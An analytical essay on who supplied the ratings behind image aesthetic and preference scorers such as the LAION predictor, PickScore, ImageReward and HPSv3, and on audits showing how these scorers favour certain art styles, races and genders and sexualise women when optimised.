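LAION describes all the ratings as answers to its question about how much people liked an image, but voters on dpchallenge.com were rating entries in themed photo contests. For a contest called "Skyscape", for example, photographers had to make the sky the subject of their photo that week. According to DPChallenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, voters see the entries in random order, rate them from 1 to 10, and must rate at least 20% of them for their votes to count. The photo with the highest average wins. The rules strictly limit editing and normally require photographers to take the picture during the contest, so AVA contains little heavily altered work.

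A vote can therefore reflect how well an entry fits the theme. A lovely sunset might do badly in a contest about garbage, and a predictor trained on the picture without the theme would learn to score it low. Average scores also differ between contests. In the first week of December 2002, entries in "Free Study II", which set no theme, averaged 5.95, while those in "Motion" averaged 5.05. The two contests may have attracted photographers of different skill. Murray and colleagues found that many of the lowest-scoring themes were gloomy or subdued, such as "Despair" (4.79), "Fear" (4.80) and "Pain" (4.82), against an average of about 5.5 for AVA as a whole. These entries may have been worse photographs, or voters may have marked them down for being unpleasant. The scores don't distinguish these explanations, so the predictor may learn to score sad pictures lower in general.

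The exact wording of the question seems to matter less. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, Offerman (2023) tested LAION's question on online workers against several alternatives, including one that asked about aesthetic value. LAION's question did as well as the others, and ranking the pictures did worse. The samples were small and every picture showed a building.

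The averages also hide some strong disagreements. Murray and colleagues describe a photo entered in the contest "Faceless" that averaged 5.46 with a variance of 5.27 (a standard deviation of 2.3). Many voters found it funny, but others may have found it rude. In the examples they looked through, photos with a wide spread of votes tended to be unconventional, while those with a narrow spread tended to have familiar subjects and styles.

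The votes on an AVA picture usually form a single bell curve rather than two opposing camps, so the average mainly leaves out how widely the votes were spread. Most pictures in the other two datasets had only one rater, so averaging loses no information about them.

### What the predictor favours

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on two art collections and analysed the scores LAION had published for 1.2 billion web images. They focused mainly on pictures that scored at least 6.5, a threshold researchers often use for high quality.

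All 1.2 billion web images had scored at least 4.5, and about one in 1,900 reached 6.5. To see which captions were unusually common among those, the team used pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI = log( P(score ≥ 6.5 | caption contains the term) / P(score ≥ 6.5) )

If pictures captioned with a certain word reached the threshold twice as often as pictures in general, the PMI would be log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. Zero means no difference, and a negative value means that pictures captioned with the word reach the threshold less often.

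"Woman" or "women" had the highest PMI of the identity terms and appeared in 15,706 captions above the threshold. Terms for men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims appeared there less often than chance would predict, while terms for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians appeared more often. Some counts were tiny, such as 20 captions with "lesbian" and 9 with "transgender".

Race is harder to read from captions. Pictures whose captions mentioned Asian or African people passed the threshold more often than those that mentioned Caucasian or European people. As Taylor and colleagues point out, this may be because people rarely mention that someone is white. A portrait of a white woman usually has the caption "portrait of a woman", so a search for "Caucasian" misses most of the white people in the collection. Searching for "white" doesn't solve this, because it also returns white dresses and black-and-white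 photos. "White" and "Latino" had the same PMI of −0.95, but there were 9,617 captions above the threshold for "white" and only 26 for "Latino".

As with CLIP's filter, the differences may also come from which sites posted the pictures. Shops and stock photo sites supplied much of the wider collection, while artists' and photographers' sites such as DeviantArt and 500px were more prominent among pictures scoring above 6.5. An experiment to rule this out has to change the person and keep the rest of the picture the same, as *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) does by varying the lightness of skin.

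Taylor and colleagues interpret the result for women as a male gaze, the habit in Western art of presenting women for men to look at. Their figures for paintings complicate this interpretation, because only 3 of 1,923 nudes in one art collection scored 6.5 or higher, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits.

#### The Metropolitan Museum

The second test used 249,351 images of works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, all showing works by Western or Japanese artists. The table covers eight of the museum's 19 departments.

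| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
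| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues interpret these results as an imperial gaze, meaning that the predictor scores the world's art by white Western taste. They also mention a simpler possibility, which the table strongly supports: the predictor gives higher scores to flat pictures than to photographs of objects. Greek and Roman art is central to the Western tradition, yet it has the lowest median of all 19 departments. European sculpture and decorative arts have nearly the same median as the arts of Africa, the Americas and Oceania, and they reached a score of 6 less often than Islamic works did.

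No African, American or Oceanian work reached a score of 6, but even that is weak evidence that these works are less likely to reach it than European sculpture and decorative arts. If the rates were the same, about two would be expected to reach 6, and there would be about a one in seven chance that none did.

Of the 177 top images, 60 were Japanese woodblock prints, mostly landscapes by Hokusai and Hiroshige. The museum's Asian collection also includes Chinese and Indian paintings, but none of them reached 6.5. Flatness does not fully explain this difference, because a preference for flat pictures would not favour Hokusai over a Chinese landscape painter. The predictor may have a cultural bias, or it may give lower scores to faded ink and to the long, narrow shape of many scrolls. A fair test would compare paintings of similar subjects, colours and condition from different cultures.

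#### WikiArt

The third collection, from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, has 81,444 images, mostly of modern Western art. Using this collection largely removes the difference between pictures and objects, but scores still differ sharply by style. About 6% of Realist works, 5% of Impressionist works and 0.5% of Cubist works scored 6.5 or higher. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored as high as 6.

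Scores vary greatly by artist. Edouard Cortès had 208 of 214 works above the threshold and Antoine Blanchard had 168 of 170. Both painted Paris streets. Picasso had one of 762, Dalí none of 479, and Warhol none of 107. Cortès and Blanchard painted 0.5% of the collection but account for about 16% of the works that scored at least 6.5. They may also account for most of the apparent advantage of cityscapes, which had the highest median score of any genre. If all their works count as cityscapes, removing them leaves about 4% of the genre at 6.5 or above, much the same as for landscapes.

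The predictor seems to give high scores to recognisable landscapes, streets and people, whether or not they look photographic. Taylor and colleagues' conclusion that it would be better described as a measure of photorealism is therefore a little too specific. At the museum, European paintings reached 6.5 about seven times as often as photographs did, and woodblock prints, with their outlines and flat areas of colour, look nothing like photographs. Impressionist works also had a slightly higher median score than Realist ones.

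The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), which describes Baidu's image generator and a new aesthetic scorer, comes close to the opposite conclusion. It reports that LAION's predictor gave disproportionately high scores to anime and casual snapshots. It calls this a bias towards non-photographic material, although snapshots are photographs. It also relies on a few pictures that Baidu's developers selected to expose each scorer's biases, which is much weaker evidence than 330,000 artworks. Still, neither art collection included anime, and high scores for it would fit the results for the woodblock prints.

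### Did the raters cause it?

The rater pool was narrow, though some of the evidence for that is thin. A count of the ratings in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions shows that 50 people dominated them, but their nationalities are Pressman's guess, and the evidence for where dpchallenge.com's voters were located comes from 41 people. The predictor is also skewed towards certain kinds of picture, but an audit of the finished predictor cannot show whether the narrow pool caused the skew.

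Taylor and colleagues write only that the large share of photographs in the training data "may explain" the preference for realism. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* says they trace the preference to those photographs and the people who rated them, which is a stronger claim.

The explanations are also too easy to come up with, because the training pictures are so mixed that almost any bias can be traced to some of them after the fact. Taylor and colleagues attributed a preference for realism to the photographs, which make up 60% of the training pictures, while Baidu's developers attributed a preference for anime to the AI-generated images, which make up 34%.

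Other causes could have produced the same skew. One is the choice of pictures. The raters judged contest photographs, generated images and logos, and probably saw few museum objects, so the predictor's score for an African mask is an extrapolation from ratings of other things. A more diverse group rating the same pictures might have produced an equally low score. CLIP could also have caused the skew, because every score depends on where CLIP places a picture in its embedding space. Training on web captions may have led CLIP to place Hokusai's famous prints near other widely admired images before anyone rated anything.

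Schuhmann's own taste is the remaining possible source of the predictor's judgments, but he probably had much less influence by choosing the model by eye than by deciding to use these three datasets. The networks he chose among were trained on the same kinds of ratings, and their errors differed only slightly. Taylor and colleagues give his taste more weight, writing that he designed the predictor to suit one white, Western man.

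Offerman found no effect of region on how much people liked pictures of buildings, which is weak evidence that the raters' location doesn't matter, although this experiment has the same limits as her others. She also compared the predictor's scores with people's ratings and found that they agreed only partly, with the largest differences at the extremes. Some of what the predictor favours may therefore reflect error rather than anyone's taste.

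In *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, Caldas Vianna argues that developers should collect ratings from the Global South and from people who rarely use computers. These ratings could also settle the question of cause if the new raters judged the same pictures as the original raters. Researchers could train a second predictor on the same CLIP embeddings and compare its scores for the museum's collection with the original predictor's. Any systematic difference would come from the raters.

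Two easier tests would need no new ratings, but Taylor and colleagues ran neither. The first is to check whether version 1 of the predictor, which was trained only on ratings of AI-generated pictures, also scores Cortès far above Picasso. If it does, dpchallenge.com's photographers are not needed to explain that result. The second is to retrain version 2 three times, leaving out a different dataset each time, which would take little computing power because the model is only a weighted sum.

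## Image preference models and the people who compared the pictures

Unlike the LAION predictor, which receives only a picture, image preference models also receive its prompt. They are trained on choices people made between pictures generated from the same prompt. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a benchmark of how faithfully generators follow prompts, still uses PickScore and ImageReward, both from 2023, alongside the newer HPSv3.

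| Scorer | Who judged | Judgments | People judging each training pair | Who wrote the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v1 | 2,659 Discord users | 25,205 choices | 1 | The same users |
| PickScore | 4,375 users of a web app | 583,747 comparisons | 1 | The same users |
| ImageReward | Annotators from a professional company | 136,892 comparisons | 1 | Discord users |
| HPSv2 | Hired annotators | 798,000 comparisons | 1 | Discord users and people captioning photos |
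| HPSv3 (new data) | Annotators from a crowdsourcing company | 1.17 million comparisons | 9 to 19, except for choices by Midjourney users | HPSv2's sources, Midjourney users and a captioning model |

Comparison counts make some of these datasets look larger than they are. ImageReward's annotators ranked four to nine pictures at a time, and a ranking of nine can produce 36 pairs. The dataset's 136,892 comparisons come from 8,878 rankings, about 15 each. If an annotator misunderstood a prompt, all the comparisons from that ranking could share the mistake.

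### Users who judged pictures from their own prompts

HPS v1 was trained on the choices of people who were not asked which picture they preferred. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, downloaded the chat history of a public Discord channel where people generated pictures with Stable Diffusion. A user typed a prompt, a bot usually returned four pictures, and the user could send one back for refinement. Wu and colleagues counted that picture as the preferred one, but users may have picked a promising picture with a fault worth fixing rather than the one they liked best.

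Users made nine or ten of the choices each on average, and none made more than 267. The choices were therefore spread much more evenly than the ratings in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, most of which came from 50 people. But Wu and colleagues had only chat logs, which did not include the users' ages, education or countries.

To collect preferences for PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (*Pick-a-Pic*, 2023) built a web app and advertised it on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Volunteers signed in with a Gmail or Discord account and agreed to the publication of their choices. The app showed each volunteer two pictures made from the volunteer's own prompt and asked them to "select their preferred option" or declare a tie. After a choice, the app kept the winning picture on the screen and replaced the other with a new one.

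By the time of the paper, 6,394 users had made 968,965 rankings. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on an earlier, filtered version of this data, with 4,375 users. They gave each prompt roughly the same total weight, so users' influence depended on how many prompts they wrote, not on how many pictures they compared. Users wrote about nine prompts each on average. Kirstain and colleagues do not report the users' ages, gender, education or countries.

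Kirstain and colleagues argue that these volunteers are better judges than paid workers because they know what they wanted from the prompt. To test how well outsiders could do, they asked "experts", their own friends and colleagues, to predict the users' choices. The experts scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing and 70.5% for PickScore, on a measure that gave half a point for some ties. Wu and colleagues similarly found that people were right 42.0% of the time when predicting which picture a Discord user had sent back, compared with 26.1% for random guessing.

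Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result "superhuman", but the model only did better than people who didn't know what the user had in mind. The low scores do support their main argument that much of what the user wanted is lost when a stranger judges the pictures.

### Hired annotators and written rules

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through a professional company and gave them detailed rules. They report that 95.8% of the annotators had at least a college-level education and that pay followed "legal market prices". They don't say how much they paid or give the annotators' number, ages or country. The rules mention machine translations of the prompts into Chinese, so the annotators probably read Chinese.

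For each prompt, an annotator rated every picture from 1 to 7 for fit to the text, fidelity (how true it was to the way things really look) and overall quality. The annotator also marked any problems and then ranked the pictures. Xu and colleagues told annotators that fidelity and harmlessness mattered more than fit to the text, unless a picture clearly fitted the text better and was only slightly worse in other respects.

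One of the researchers' examples of low fidelity is a person eating noodles with their hands. People in southern India and Sri Lanka commonly eat string hoppers, a rice noodle dish, by hand. An annotator from Colombo who followed the instructions would have had to mark down a realistic picture. This skew would come from the instructions, so a more diverse rater pool would not remove it.

Some prompts were full of Western cultural references and artists' names. The rules allowed annotators to look up unfamiliar words with a search engine, or to ignore a word if it didn't seem to affect the score and judge the picture as a whole. Some annotators may therefore have judged a picture "in the style of" a painter without knowing the painter's work.

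Xu and colleagues tested applicants and rejected those who agreed too little with the researchers and with other annotators. Even after this screening, two annotators agreed on only 65.3% of pairs, and two researchers on 71.2%. Since only one annotator ranked the images for each prompt, a second would have disagreed with about a third of the comparisons. Inspectors checked the work, but there was no majority vote. Xu and colleagues took their test prompts from annotators who agreed more with the researchers, so ImageReward's reported accuracy of 65.1% measures how well it predicts the choices of those particular annotators.

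HPSv2 was also trained on rankings by hired annotators, who judged pictures on aesthetic appeal and fit to the prompt. Each group of training pictures was ranked by one annotator. Many developers now use a later version, HPSv2.1, which was one of the rewards in Xue and colleagues' DanceGRPO experiments. The makers of HPSv2.1 have never released its training data, so outsiders cannot find out who the raters were.

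### What they were comparing

These datasets overlap more in who wrote the prompts than in who judged the pictures. ImageReward's prompts come from DiffusionDB, which Wu and colleagues trace to the same Discord server that HPS v1's choices came from. HPSv2 combined DiffusionDB prompts, from which ChatGPT had removed words about style, with captions of ordinary photographs. HPSv3 reused HPSv2's prompts. A small community of early Stable Diffusion users therefore helped decide what three later sets of annotators looked at. In ImageReward's data, 38% of the prompts were about people and 27% about art.

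Nearly all the pictures were AI-generated. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), an audit of how these scorers treat good-looking people, describes HPSv3 as the only scorer tested that was also trained on real images. However, HPSv2's dataset contains about 28,000 real photographs, mostly of low quality.

The developers handled sexual content differently. Wu and colleagues removed pictures that the Discord bot's detector flagged. Kirstain and colleagues blocked certain phrases and banned users who generated sexual or otherwise unsuitable pictures, but they acknowledge that some of these pictures remained. Xu and colleagues allowed nudity when the prompt called for art, but treated it as a violation when the picture showed a real person. The same nude could have won in Pick-a-Pic because the user wanted one and lost in ImageReward.

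### How HPSv3 filtered its annotators and their votes

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, tried to get more reliable judgments in four steps:

1. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs of pictures, with what the paper calls an 80% convergence rate.
2. Each applicant judged 20 of those pairs and had to match the artists on at least 16.
3. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each new pair.
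4. Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 only on those new pairs where their confidence in the annotators' agreement was at least 95%.

The entry test is very good at excluding careless people, since someone guessing at random would pass only 0.6% of the time. But someone whose honest choices matched the artists' on 70% of pairs would pass only 24% of the time. If the convergence rate means that a typical artist matched the majority on 80% of pairs, even a typical artist would fail 37% of the time.

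Ma and colleagues give no formula for confidence. It can't be the share of votes, because in one of their examples eight votes out of nine gave a confidence of 0.98. This matches a standard significance test, since if nine people chose at random, at least eight would choose a given picture about 2% of the time. The following figures show how often a pair would pass if at least eight of nine annotators had to agree. They are only a guide, because the paper's other example doesn't fit this formula.

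| Share of people who prefer one of the pictures | Chance that the pair passes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 60% | 7% |
| 70% | 20% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 90% | 77% |

Careless work is a problem with paid annotation. In both of Ma and colleagues' examples, the fastest annotator decided in about a second. Random clicks would make a clear preference look like a near-even split, and a scorer trained on them would learn less about what people like. Requiring near-unanimity also makes some sense for a reward used to train a generator for everyone, because a developer may not want to train it towards something that 40% of people dislike.

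People disagree even when they are paying attention. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) analyses ratings of 11,723 artworks by 553 people. Individual differences made up 62% of the variation in the ratings. Each person's preference for abstract or figurative art was almost the same in two separate halves of the artworks (a correlation of 0.96), which people clicking at random could not have produced, though carelessness could still explain some of the variation. For a set of photographs, individual differences made up 46% of the variation. Disagreement may be lower still when one of two pictures has an obvious fault, such as a hand with six fingers.

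A scorer can still rate one picture far above the other when their pair was removed from training for being contested. If HPSv3 had learned from every vote on a pair that split 60 to 40, the Bradley-Terry formula would have pushed the gap between the two scores towards 0.4. Without that pair, the scorer extrapolates from pairs on which people agreed, and nothing directly keeps the gap small. Contested pictures may also be the more original ones, as Taylor and colleagues point out about AVA's photographs.

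Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5% in their data, compared with 59.9% in HPSv2's, and treat this as a sign of better annotation. Better annotation may explain part of the difference, but choosing annotators who agree with the same artists raises agreement whether or not their work is more careful. The new dataset also includes comparisons between good photographs and the output of old generators, and those pairs are probably easy to judge.

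#### Who passed the test

HPSv3's annotators included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. Of these annotators, 88.95% were aged 18 to 40 and 56.13% were women. Ma and colleagues say the age range is an advantage because young people know current trends, and that the group captures the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". They thank Fuxi Youling Crowdsourcing, a Chinese company, for supplying the annotators, but don't report how many there were, where they lived or what they earned.

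*XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of ratings of art, fashion and landscapes, discloses much more in a few sentences, so readers can see how its pool of raters is also narrow. Of its 145 raters, 125 came from the mailing list of the researchers' institution. Nearly 70% of those 125 were men, so the researchers recruited 20 more women through a staffing agency. All the raters had to be proficient in Japanese.

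HPSv3 annotators were instructed to choose the picture they preferred after considering detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities. They were also told to "not only consider the text and image correlation", so a beautiful picture that left out part of the prompt could win.

These annotators, instructions and filters produced less than half of HPSv3's training pairs. Of the 1.52 million pairs, 652,000 are new ones that passed the 95% threshold. The rest are 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 from HPSv2's data, 150,000 from choices by Midjourney users and 120,000 from ImageReward. HPSv3's rater pool therefore includes most of the groups described above, and the age and gender figures cover only some of its raters.

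Another scorer influenced which pictures the annotators saw. Ma and colleagues collected about 5 million real images and selected 58,000 of them using a retrained version of LAION's aesthetic predictor. They retrained it because they found that the original was strongly biased toward oil paintings. They don't report who rated the 20,000 images they used to retrain it.

### Whether the source of the choices matters

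Ma and colleagues also trained the HPSv3 model separately on each of the older datasets and tested how often each version predicted the choices in all of them. The results help to show whether these differences in the data affect the finished scorer.

| Trained on | ImageReward's choices | Pick-a-Pic's choices | HPSv2's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.5% | 64.4% | 80.5% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% |
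| HPSv2's data | 62.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% |

For each source tested, the model trained on that source's choices predicted them best. Training on Pick-a-Pic instead of ImageReward improved predictions of Pick-a-Pic's choices by 6.2 points and worsened predictions of ImageReward's by 4.5. The models all used the same backbone, so it can't explain the difference.

The experiment does not show that differences between the people who compared the pictures caused the result, because the datasets also differ in size, prompts, pictures and instructions. For example, ImageReward's annotators had to penalise harmful pictures, while Pick-a-Pic's volunteers could choose whichever picture they liked.

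Training on the full mixture worked better than training on any of the older datasets alone, including for predicting Pick-a-Pic's unfiltered choices (72.8%). Adding the filtered data evidently didn't stop HPSv3 from predicting ordinary users' choices. This supports the filtering, though the larger amount of data could also explain the improvement.

### Judges without a rater pool

HPSv3's backbone is Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model that can answer questions about pictures. Developers can also ask such a model to rate a picture without training it on preference data. The ratings then have no dedicated rater pool behind them and depend on what the model learned in its general training. In one prompt from *Agreement Is Not Fidelity* (2026), a study of these models as substitutes for human audiences, the model has to judge art "the way a typical viewer would" and determine for itself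 who that viewer is.

Li, Po and colleagues (2025), in *AesBiasBench*, looked for the people whose judgments such models most resemble. They asked 19 models to judge 31,220 photographs in three ways: technical quality, aesthetic appeal and the emotion the picture evokes. They then compared the answers with those of human raters grouped by gender, age and education. For each group g, they calculated

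AAS(g) = S(g) − S̄

where S(g) measures how similar the model's answers are to the group's, and S̄ is the average similarity across all groups of that kind, such as all the age groups. The group with the highest AAS, or aesthetic alignment score, is the one the model most resembles.

Seventeen of the 19 models were closer to women's ratings than to men's in all three tasks. When the models judged appeal, 17 were also closest to people aged 22 to 25, and 17 to people with a university education. Li and colleagues compared gender, age and education separately, so they did not test university-educated women aged 22 to 25 as a group, although they summarise the results as alignment with that group. The counts imply that at least 13 models had all three results. For technical quality, only 12 models were closest to people aged 22 to 25, and no more than seven were closest to any one education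 level.

When Li and colleagues specified a gender in the prompt for the emotion task, 17 models' ratings moved closer to men's. The models they tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

The human ratings came from PARA, a dataset that Yang, Xu and colleagues built at the Chinese phone maker OPPO and Xidian University and described in *Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment with Rich Attributes* (2022). Its 438 raters each needed more than six months' experience of data annotation. Yang and colleagues sought variety in age, gender, education and personality but don't report the raters' countries. The education levels, which include technical secondary school and junior college, suggest that most were in China.

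Group size could have affected the result. If each group's ratings are averaged, a larger group's average contains less random error, so it could look closer to the models' scores even if the group's preferences are no more similar to them. The benchmark is also limited by its choice of groups. PARA's oldest age group is 35 to 40, so a model whose scores matched the preferences of 60-year-olds would still appear closest to some group aged 40 or under. Li and colleagues ran a second test on LAPIS, a set of artworks whose raters also gave their nationality, but they analysed only gender, age and education.

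## What happens to race and gender when image scores are maximised

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested whether maximising scores from PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, CLIP or the LAION predictor changes who appears in a picture, even though nobody trained the first three to judge people by race or gender. They first optimised pictures and recorded how the people in them changed, then scored sets of matched pictures to look for the reason.

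To optimise a picture they used ReNO, which adjusts a generator's starting noise. Write e for the noise, p for the prompt, G(e, p) for the picture and R for the score. Each step replaces the noise with

e + η · ∇[K(e) + λ · R(G(e, p), p)]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the noise, K is the term that keeps the noise looking ordinary, η sets the size of the step and λ sets how much the score counts. They took 100 steps for each picture, on three generators that turn noise into a picture in one go: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α.

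### More sexualised pictures, mostly of women

The prompts for this test named a gender, usually with a race and an everyday situation, such as riding a bike or holding a book. A classifier then sorted the pictures into four levels of sexual content, and Abdel Magid and colleagues counted everything above the lowest level as sexualised.

Optimising for PickScore raised the share of sexualised pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The largest increase, 25 points, came with PixArt-α. Some optimised pictures showed people undressed or in sexual poses, although no prompt included either. Optimising for ImageReward or the LAION predictor also affected women more than men, at least with SD-Turbo.

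The threshold for flagging a picture was low, so some of these pictures may be only mildly suggestive, and the classifier may flag women more readily than men. But the team also measured, without the classifier, the share of each visible person that was bare skin, excluding the face. That share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on keeping fine-tuned generators varied, suggests a reason. ChatGPT's editing of HPSv2's prompts also reduced their sexual content, whereas PickScore's volunteers wrote theirs freely. The paper warns that training on PickScore may therefore produce more sexual pictures even when the prompt is innocent. Volunteers who asked for a sexualised woman presumably chose the picture that came closest, so PickScore may have learned to reward sexualised pictures of women even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. An earlier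 analysis, which Abdel Magid and colleagues cite, found child sexual abuse material in the volunteers' dataset despite moderation.

### How people of other races became White

The second test used prompts that don't mention race, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". A neutral scorer should leave the doctor's race alone. But generators given such prompts draw too few people from some groups to test this efficiently, so Abdel Magid and colleagues searched for noise that would produce a particular kind of person:

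1. They chose 15 occupations, four racial groups and two genders, and had another generator, FLUX.1-dev, draw three reference pictures of each combination.
2. Starting from random noise, they took 200 steps towards a picture whose CLIP embedding resembled the references. The prompt at this stage named the gender and the occupation.
3. They took another 200 steps with the neutral prompt, so that the noise alone would produce, for example, a Black female doctor.
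4. They optimised this noise for one of the scores and compared the person's apparent race before and after.

To classify race, they used the Chicago Face Database, which contains portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender. They averaged the CLIP embeddings of the portraits in each of eight groups and assigned every generated picture to the group with the nearest average.

The search often failed. Of the 1,800 starting pictures, 1,114 (62%) counted as White, 461 as Black, 147 as Asian and 78 as Latino.

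The first two columns of figures below give the share of non-White starting pictures that became White, averaged over the three groups. The last column gives the White share of all 1,800 pictures after maximising the score, calculated from the published transition rates.

| Score | Became White when maximising | Became White when minimising | White share after maximising |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 89.2% | 25.4% | 95% |
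| ImageReward | 76.1% | 30.4% | 90% |
| CLIP score | 36.2% | 13.9% | 67% |
| PickScore | 21.0% | 23.6% | 54% |
| LAION predictor | 19.9% | 27.4% | 44% |
| Incompression (no human data) | 19.6% | 10.5% | 61% |

The last row, Incompression, is a baseline that measures how much fine detail a picture contains, using the same 8-by-8-pixel blocks as the JPEG format, so it has no raters, captions or training data. According to the paper's main text, it rewards fine detail, but the formula in the appendix rewards the lack of it. Either way, maximising it turned between 10% and 20% of non-White pictures White, probably because the noise that produces a Black female doctor from a neutral prompt is hard to find, and almost any change moves the picture back towards what the generator usually draws.

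Minimising the score is the better control. Searching for high HPSv2 scores turned 89% of people White, while searching for low scores turned 25% White and changed 16% of the White starting pictures to Black. If HPSv2 merely disturbed the picture, both searches should turn about the same number of people White. ImageReward and CLIP score show the same kind of difference.

Maximising PickScore turned non-White people White about as often as the baseline did, and it turned 16% of White people Black. Maximising the LAION predictor's score reduced the White share from 62% to 44%. The paper's general claim that optimising for these scores collapses demographic diversity is therefore true of HPSv2 and ImageReward, but not of all the scorers it tested.

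Gender changed less than race. Maximising ImageReward turned 39% of women into men and 10% of men into women, while maximising CLIP score turned 26% of women into men and 13% of men into women. For HPSv2 the two rates were nearly equal. Eight of the 15 occupations came with a phrase such as "in her kitchen" or "in his kitchen". If the neutral prompts kept those pronouns, the pronouns would have prevented some changes in gender, and the true effect would be larger.

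The direction of change also depends on the prompt. When *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* optimised plain pictures of faces for HPSv2.1, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. A newer version of a scorer can also behave differently. In *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), an audit mainly about video, adding HPSv2.0 to CLIP score moved a measure of gender bias from −0.07 to 0.60, but adding HPSv2.1 moved it only to −0.10.

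### Using CLIP to judge CLIP's relatives

This test uses embeddings from CLIP models to classify each person's race, but HPSv2, PickScore and the LAION predictor also use CLIP as their backbone, and CLIP score uses nothing else. Optimisation can exploit quirks in an embedding that people would not notice, so a picture could move closer to the White average without the person looking any whiter.

The use of CLIP in both the scorers and the classifier is unlikely to explain most of the drift. ImageReward uses BLIP instead of CLIP and still turned 76% of non-White people White. The LAION predictor uses the same version of CLIP as the classifier, but it moved pictures away from White.

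Ordinary classification errors can't explain this result either. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found that CLIP correctly identified the race of generated people 95.3% of the time when the prompt had specified it. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) found an accuracy of about 85%. Both papers had CLIP choose between written labels instead of comparing faces with portraits, and neither used optimised pictures. Still, an error rate of 5% or 15% could not by itself produce HPSv2's 89%. Latino people are especially hard to classify from appearance, but leaving them out hardly changes HPSv2's result, because 93% of Asian people and 86% of Black people became White.

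Noise optimisation also differs from fine-tuning, especially here, where it started from noise that the team had selected. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* fine-tuned a generator of celebrity faces on PickScore, and its non-White faces often became White. Optimising noise for PickScore had no such effect. The generator may explain the difference, since celebrity photos probably offer more White faces to move towards, but the figures in the table still can't predict what fine-tuning will do.

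### Scoring matched pictures

Optimisation shows what kind of images a score leads to, but not how the scorer rates different people in otherwise similar pictures. Chen, Du and colleagues tried to measure this directly in *MJ-Bench* (2024). They edited pictures of people in 80 occupations to vary age, race, gender, nationality and religion, then measured how much each scorer's results differed across the versions. An unbiased scorer would give every version the same score.

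A spread doesn't show which group scores higher. Two of the benchmark's three measures also divide by the average score, so they depend on a scorer's arbitrary scale. One of them is 1 − σ/μ, where σ is the standard deviation and μ the mean. If two versions of a picture score 20 and 21, the result is 0.98, which looks almost perfectly fair. Subtracting 19 from every score doesn't change which version scores higher or by how much, but the scores become 1 and 2 and the result falls to 0.67.

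Abdel Magid and colleagues avoided both problems. They standardised the scores, so that every scorer had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then fitted a regression for each scorer, dataset and prompt:

score = β0 + β1 · race + β2 · gender + β3 · (race × gender) + error

Here β2 is the average score of the women's pictures minus that of the men's, and β3 measures differences that appear only for particular combinations, such as Black women. The pictures came from three sets of counterfactual images. CausalFace contains faces alone, while SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS show people in settings such as workplaces.

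On average across the scorers, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the widest gender gaps named an occupation. The paper does not report what share of all the prompts did, so it's hard to tell how far this exceeds chance. The gaps were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, perhaps because a uniform or an office shows what the person does, so the face affects the score less.

Men's faces also tended to score higher for jobs that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists as mostly male, and women's faces for jobs it lists as mostly female. A scorer with this pattern rewards a picture of a female nurse over an equally accurate picture of a male one. However, men's faces scored higher in a substantial number of mostly female jobs, while women's faces did not score higher in mostly male jobs.

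To compare races, the team ranked the groups within each matched set by score and averaged the ranks. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, and ranked White men above White women. This happened even with unflattering prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person", so White faces seem to have a general advantage.

VQAScore, by contrast, ranked White people above Black people for positive descriptions and Black people above White people for negative ones. The score is the probability that a visual question-answering model answers "Yes" when asked whether a picture shows the text. Because of these rankings, a generator rewarded with VQAScore could draw more White people when asked for someone trustworthy and more Black people when asked for someone threatening. An audit that averaged over all prompts could miss this because the two effects would partly cancel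 out.

Ranks show which group scores higher but not by how much, and they do not always predict the effect of optimisation. PickScore slightly favoured White people in the rankings, yet maximising it reduced the share of White people in the images, perhaps because the rankings covered only ordinary pictures.

The matched pictures also differ in more than race, and Abdel Magid and colleagues mention earrings, facial hair and small changes in the background. All three datasets consist of generated images, so a generator that draws one group with better lighting or fewer faults would create a score gap unrelated to how the scorer treats race.

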